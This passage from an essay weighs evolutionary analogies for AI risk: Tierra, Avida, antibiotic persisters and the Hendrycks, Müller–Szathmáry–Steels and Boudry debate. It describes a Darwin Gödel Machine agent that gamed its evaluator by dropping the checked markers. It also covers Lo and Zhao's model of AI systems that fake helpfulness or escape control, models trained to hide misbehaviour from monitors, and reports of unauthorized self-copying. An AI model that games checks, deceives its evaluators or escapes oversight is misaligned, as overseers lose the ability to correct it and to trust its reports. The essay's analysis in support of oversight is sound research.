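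Another difficulty is that selection in Tierra favoured whichever programs were copying fastest at that moment, even when this made copying harder for the next generation. Parasites spread until hosts were scarce, and then most of the parasites failed to reproduce. An agent that wanted as many parasites as possible would have limited their spread sooner.

von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, makes a narrower complaint. He agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description would miss real patterns in selection. But explaining what a person does takes beliefs as well as desires, and he argues that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs do no work, because she simply does what she "desires". The point is easy to check against Ofria's repair. To explain why the halting response lost its value, nobody needs to say that selection mistakenly believed the old numbers were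 still in use.

Talk of Mother Nature does harm when it suggests abilities that selection lacks, and the most important of those is foresight.

### Foresight and dormant bacteria

Dennett quotes Lewontin's remark that "the dynamics of natural selection does not include foresight". People use foresight to accept a loss now for a gain later, and to prepare for something that has never happened before. Selection cannot favor a harmful step because of a benefit that comes later, though a population may get through such a step by luck, as some did on the way to EQU.

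Evolved designs can look planned because a trait often acquires a second use. Lehman and colleagues mention the theory that feathers first evolved in dinosaurs to regulate temperature and only later served for flight. Early feathers spread because they were useful at the time, though in hindsight they look like preparation for flight. People don't notice the many traits that never acquired a second use.

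Preparation for a future rule is less clear-cut, as bacteria show. In 1944 the bacteriologist Joseph Bigger reported that penicillin killed nearly all the staphylococci in a culture but left a few alive. He named these survivors *persisters* and grew new cultures from them. Penicillin killed the new bacteria as easily as the old, so the survivors had not been genetically resistant.

Balaban and colleagues (2004), in *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch*, watched individual *E. coli* cells, mostly from strains that produce unusually many persisters, before, during and after treatment with ampicillin. The cells that survived had been growing slowly or not at all before treatment. Ampicillin kills cells as they build new cell wall, so it does little to dormant cells. In one type of persister, cells switched into this state at random during growth. In another, starvation triggered the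 switch.

A cell that goes dormant before the antibiotic arrives looks as if it had anticipated the danger. A short calculation shows how selection can produce the same result. Suppose that bacteria multiply 100-fold on an ordinary day, and that on one day in ten an antibiotic kills every active cell. Each day a random share *d* of the cells is dormant, neither growing nor dying. On an ordinary day the population grows by a factor of 100(1 − *d*) + *d*, and on an antibiotic day it shrinks to a fraction *d*. Over nine ordinary days and one antibiotic day:

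**total growth = [100(1 − *d*) + *d*]<sup>9</sup> × *d***

| Share dormant (*d*) | Growth over ten days | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 3% |
| 1% | 9.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 23% |
| 10% | 3.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 100% |
| 50% | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3% |
| 90% | 2.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> | almost 0 |

A lineage with no dormant cells grows fastest until the first antibiotic day, when it dies out. The best share of dormant cells is about one in ten, the same as the frequency of antibiotic days. No cell has to predict when the drug will come. Lineages leave the most descendants when their share of dormant cells happens to match how often the drug has come in the past. Ofria's programs that computed a function only some of the time also benefited from chance, although it helped them get past a test rather than wait one out.

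Real persisters are usually much rarer than one in ten, and researchers disagree about how far dormancy evolved because of antibiotics rather than starvation. But selection can adjust it. Fridman and colleagues (2014), in *Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations*, gave *E. coli* ampicillin every day for three, five or eight hours and let the survivors regrow. Within about ten rounds, the bacteria had evolved to delay their growth for roughly as long as the treatment lasted. The same concentration of the drug still stopped them growing, so they had not become resistant in the ordinary sense.

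So selection can prepare a population for a rule that the population has met repeatedly. A population may also survive a new rule because of a trait that spread for some other reason. For example, dormancy that evolved during famines would protect bacteria from their first antibiotic. But selection can't favour a trait now because of a rule that will first apply next year, whereas the owners in the first town could prepare for such a rule after reading a notice.

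Because of this difference, an experimenter could test for foresight by announcing a new rule and checking whether behaviour changes before enforcing it. Avida organisms would not respond, because the announcement is not among their inputs and does not affect how many copies they leave. A system in which a language model writes the changes might respond if the announcement were in the prompt.

### Predicting failure and assigning blame

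Intent helps predict whether a constraint will fail only if it changes which variants arise or how many copies they leave. It might produce better variants, for example, or let a program prepare for a fix to the constraint. Intent had no such effect in Avida, and the constraint still failed. So evidence that a program has no goals is a poor reason to trust a weak test.

Blame requires more, because people normally blame someone for breaking a rule only if that person could have known about it and acted differently because of it. An Avida organism could not have known that there was a rule. If anyone was responsible for the test's failure, it was Ofria, who wrote it, but he had a fair excuse because the problem was new to him. An experimenter who reused a test with the same known fault would have a weaker excuse.

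Deception falls between the two, because the word has a broad and a narrow meaning. Biologists often call a signal deceptive if it evolved because it misleads its receiver. By that definition, barnyard grass deceives farmers, and the organisms that stopped replicating deceived Ofria's test. In the narrower, everyday sense, a deceiver tries to make someone believe something false, which neither the grass nor the organisms did. Ray's "deceptive hosts" in Tierra are deceptive at most in the broad sense, and they misled another program's processor.

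The choice of meaning matters in practice because some remedies work only on agents that anticipate them. A restaurant owner who hears that the fine for a dirty kitchen has doubled may start cleaning every day, even if no inspector ever visits. Programs in an Avida population can't anticipate deletion, so it affects the population only when the system carries it out.

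## Whether the experiments tell us about AI systems outside the laboratory

The argument that self-copying software could evolve beyond human control is about as old as Tierra. Farmer and Belin made this argument about artificial life-forms in a 1991 essay, published the same year as Ray's first paper on Tierra, and said that people should act early to influence how they evolved. Artificial life still depended on people to reproduce. Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that Farmer and Belin described this dependence as a symbiosis, which could give way to autonomous systems that modify themselves.

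The current dispute is about whether AI development is more like Tierra, where programs copied themselves, or more like farming, where people decide which plants and animals breed.

### From competing companies to evolvable AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development in a competitive economy will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. There are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones.

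*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, explains why Hendrycks thinks selection among AI systems would be dangerous. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Organisms evolve to help others under special conditions, such as when the others are relatives or return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will hold for AI systems far more capable than people. He therefore expects the most selfish and dominant systems to survive.

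In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels say they think this kind of evolution may begin soon, though they don't claim it already has. They distinguish two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control.

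They take examples of both breeder and ecosystem scenarios from digital evolution. Searches guided by a fitness function are breeder scenarios, and Tierra is an ecosystem scenario, although it ran inside a virtual machine. They also describe some newer methods, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, as "edging closer" to an ecosystem.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees about the Darwin Gödel Machine, pointing out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the benchmarks that largely decide which of its agents reproduce. He is right about the benchmarks, but one agent still got a perfect score by no longer writing the markers that the evaluator looked for.

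Most of the loopholes in evolved patches, robots and simulated animals also appeared in searches where the experimenter decided what bred. A breeder scenario therefore offers little protection against loopholes, but it does stop a program from spreading merely because it is good at spreading. For example, the GenProg program that returned an empty list would have gained nothing from being able to copy itself onto another computer.

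### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard these as a minimum. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian depending partly on how faithfully traits are copied and whether traits pass only from parent to offspring. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and make large changes with some understanding of what those changes will do. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more foresight directs the changes, the less the process resembles natural selection in the wild.

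"The Selfish Machine?" compares the development of AI systems to domestication. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want AI systems to be helpful and obedient, so they select for those traits. In this view, selfishness and a drive for dominance would become likely only if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

The PNAS paper objects that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes involved, adds that an organism doesn't need superior intelligence to harm another, as with the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals.

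Boudry offers the counterexample that programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without the programs becoming harder to control. But a chess program can normally affect only the next move, so it has little opportunity to escape control. Even a game-playing program can cause trouble when its moves have wider effects, as the evolved tic-tac-toe player did when its distant moves crashed its opponents.

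Another objection is that no central authority controls the breeding of AI systems. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and platforms may favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders. He counts a criminal who selects an AI system for hacking as a breeder too, and attributes the harm to the criminal's intentions.

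Barnyard grass is a difficult case for that reply. Farmers determined which plants survived in their fields, but they never controlled the grass's reproduction or wanted it to look like rice. If a platform removes accounts that look automated and other people keep copying the software behind the remaining ones, the software could come to look more human without anyone intending it.

The two sides also disagree about testing. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to detect. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses. A developer who tests it 1,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but the system will fail about 100 times in a million uses.

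In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this carries some risk but notes that dog breeders also judged animals by outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison leaves out how long breeders observed their dogs. A breeder who lives with a dog sees it in the conditions where its behaviour matters, which is closer to Ofria's final repair in Avida than to his separate test.

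### Whether control selects for escape

According to Müller and colleagues, any imperfect attempt to contain an evolving AI system is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it selects most strongly for ways to evade containment. They compare such attempts to antibiotics, whose widespread use promotes resistance. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete".

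In the earlier example, evasion gave programs no advantage if the system tested few of them. Evasion also has to be possible. No program in Tierra, for example, evolved a way to write to a neighbour's memory.

Imperfect control can also eliminate a population before any program evades it. Suppose 1,000 programs are copying themselves on the internet, and defenders delete enough of them that each generation is half the size of the last. The population will produce only about 1,000 more programs (500 + 250 + 125 and so on) before it dies out. If each generation is *R* times the size of the last, with *R* below 1, the population will produce about 1,000 × *R* ÷ (1 − *R*) more programs. The table gives the chance that at least one of these can evade the defenders, for two rates of mutations that allow evasion.

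| Size of each generation relative to the last | Programs still to come | Evader appears if 1 in 100,000 copies evades | Evader appears if 1 in 1,000 copies evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 9% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 99,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

Defenders who delete programs quickly can therefore succeed without perfect control, provided that evasion is hard to produce. If a language model writes the changes, evasion may not be hard to produce, and in that case the right-hand column is the better guide. "Absolute and complete" control would be safest, but the argument from evolution doesn't show that anything less is bound to fail.

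### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing analogue to feral AI. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, but defenders update their software long before it infects every computer. This contest has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe, and he expects the same from feral AI, with domesticated AI systems helping to hunt it down. A reply on Boudry's Substack strengthens the comparison by describing viruses as "constantly mutating" in the wild since the 1980s.

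But Boudry and Friederich's own paper lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they reproduce without mutation. People have made most of the improvements to viruses. Some viruses do alter their own code, as Boudry mentions, but their programmers designed them to, usually so that antivirus software wouldn't recognize them.

Viruses are therefore good evidence that defenders can contain self-copying software, but much weaker evidence that they can contain self-copying software that also evolves. Ordinary machine code may be too brittle to evolve much, as Ray suspected, which may be one reason viruses have not evolved as Tierra's programs did. A language model's edits are far less likely than random mutations to break a program, so an AI system that rewrote its own software might not have the same limitation.

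Boudry also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In Tierra, parasites never wiped out the hosts they needed, but hyper-parasites, which didn't need parasites, drove them to extinction. Lo and Zhao's model gives a similar result for AI. An AI population that needs people to restore it after failures can't drive human numbers to zero, because it collapses as those numbers decline, while an AI population that can restore itself may continue to grow.

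### A model of compliance, display and escape

Another part of Lo and Zhao's paper uses a mathematical model, not observations of AI systems, to analyse what happens when people try to control which AI systems reproduce. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts because the quantities involved are hard to estimate.

In the model, people evaluate AI systems and restrict the copying of any they judge to be self-directed, meaning that the system uses all its resources to reproduce and none to help people. Each system inherits one of four types of behaviour:

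- **Self-direction.** The system puts all its resources into copying and risks the penalty.
- **Compliance.** It helps people, which reduces its copies by a fraction *c*.
- **Display.** It remains self-directed but spends a fraction *c*<sub>D</sub> on appearing helpful, and always passes the evaluation.
- **Escape.** It spends a fraction *c*<sub>E</sub> on copying itself through channels that people don't control, where no penalty applies.

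Let π be the penalty, the fraction of its copies that a system loses when evaluators classify it as self-directed. Let ε be the chance that the evaluators make a mistake. A self-directed system then escapes the penalty with probability ε, and a compliant one receives it with the same probability. The number of copies each type leaves, relative to a system with no costs or penalties, is:

- self-direction: 1 − (1 − ε)π
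- compliance: (1 − *c*)(1 − επ)
- display: 1 − *c*<sub>D</sub>
- escape: 1 − *c*<sub>E</sub>

The type that leaves the most copies takes over. Compliance leaves more than self-direction when the penalty is above a lower limit:

**π > *c* ÷ (1 − 2ε + *c*ε)**

It leaves more than both display and escape when the penalty is below an upper limit, which depends on whichever of those two is cheaper:

**π < (cheaper of *c*<sub>D</sub> and *c*<sub>E</sub>, minus *c*) ÷ [ε(1 − *c*)]**

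Lo and Zhao give an example in which compliance costs 10 per cent, display 15 per cent and escape 20 per cent, and evaluators are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Compliance then takes over only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56.

| Penalty | Self-direction | Compliance | Display | Escape | Type that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-direction |
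| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliance |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

The harshest penalty favours display because evaluators sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake. Compliant systems lose 3 per cent of their copies to these mistakes at a penalty of 0.3 and 9 per cent at 0.9, while the loss from display is the same at both penalties. If escape led to a smaller loss than display, it would take over at high penalties instead. False alarms helped evaders in the earlier example for the same reason.

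More accurate evaluation removes the problem. With the same costs, if evaluators were wrong 5 per cent of the time, compliance would take over under any penalty above about 0.11, even a complete ban on copying. If they were wrong 30 per cent of the time, no penalty could favour compliance. The same would be true at any level of accuracy if appearing helpful cost less than being helpful.

The upper limit also depends on the assumption that display always works. If evaluators caught 5 per cent of the systems that used it, compliance in the example would take over at every penalty above the lower limit, because harsher penalties would also reduce the number of copies that systems using display leave. So in the model, harsh penalties are a problem when evaluators punish honest systems noticeably more often than they punish convincing fakes.

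There is some evidence of display in AI training. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. This weakens Boudry's argument that companies retrain their models whenever they see deception, since companies can only retrain against what they see. But the concealment resulted from developers training the models, not from copies competing to reproduce.

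Even if compliance takes over, it may not last. Suppose people stop controlling which systems reproduce and instead help all systems equally. If helping people lowers a system's reproduction by 5 per cent per generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of fully compliant systems to self-directed ones falls to about 8 per cent of its earlier value (0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.077). If display had taken over while the controls were in force, the population would already be self-directed when they ended, and its behaviour would no longer look helpful.

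### What deployed AI would have to be like

The results from Tierra and Avida would apply directly to AI systems only if those systems made copies of themselves that went on to make further copies. The copies would also have to inherit differences, some of which affected how many further copies they made.

When people do the copying, AI development already loosely meets these conditions. Developers build new versions from old ones, so changes are inherited, and companies and users decide which versions to keep. This is a breeder scenario, so GenProg and the simulated robots are a better guide to it than Tierra. They suggest that developers should expect systems that pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check.

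There is less evidence on AI systems that copy themselves. In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues cite two preprints, one reporting that AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and the other that language models exploited security faults to make unauthorized copies of themselves. They write that the reported copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin.

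An AI system that copies its files exactly produces identical copies, so there are no differences for selection to act on. Differences could arise if a system rewrote its own instructions or software and passed the changes on. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this, but under its developers' control. As Müller and colleagues describe the preprints, neither shows a system making copies of itself that inherited differences and outcompeted one another because of them. Incidents in which AI agents pursued a task past its limits don't show this either, because an agent working towards a goal can get round a restriction without any selection among copies.

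The first two conditions could be met well before the third, and even then a population would need time. Boudry argues that a drive for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. That may be true of a general drive, but programs can evolve a way around a particular rule much faster. In Feldt's aircraft-braking experiment, evolved programs exploited a numerical fault almost immediately.

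Müller and colleagues also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because it can improve its own design and pass on what it has learned. If that happens, the system would be no easier to control, but the results from Avida would be a poorer guide to it, because much of its change would come from its own knowledge and less from selection.

Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but they differ on how urgent the danger is. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that this principle takes no account of the benefits lost when a technology is given up, and cites the opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples.

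A ban also requires a way to recognize which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, code or other changes persist and can be inherited
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its tools
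- whether anything selects among the variants, including rewards, market success or evasion
- whether it has access to an outside environment, such as a browser or cloud computers

They would require developers of high-impact systems to keep records of each lineage. They would also make release depend on conditions such as the system not deploying itself without supervision and not acquiring cloud computing on its own. Their letter doesn't set numerical limits, but an auditor could check several of these conditions with a yes or no.

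The lineage records may be the most useful part of the proposal. If deployed systems had records like the archive that exposed the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers, an auditor could compare how many copies came from versions with and without a particular change, and see whether selection was favouring it.
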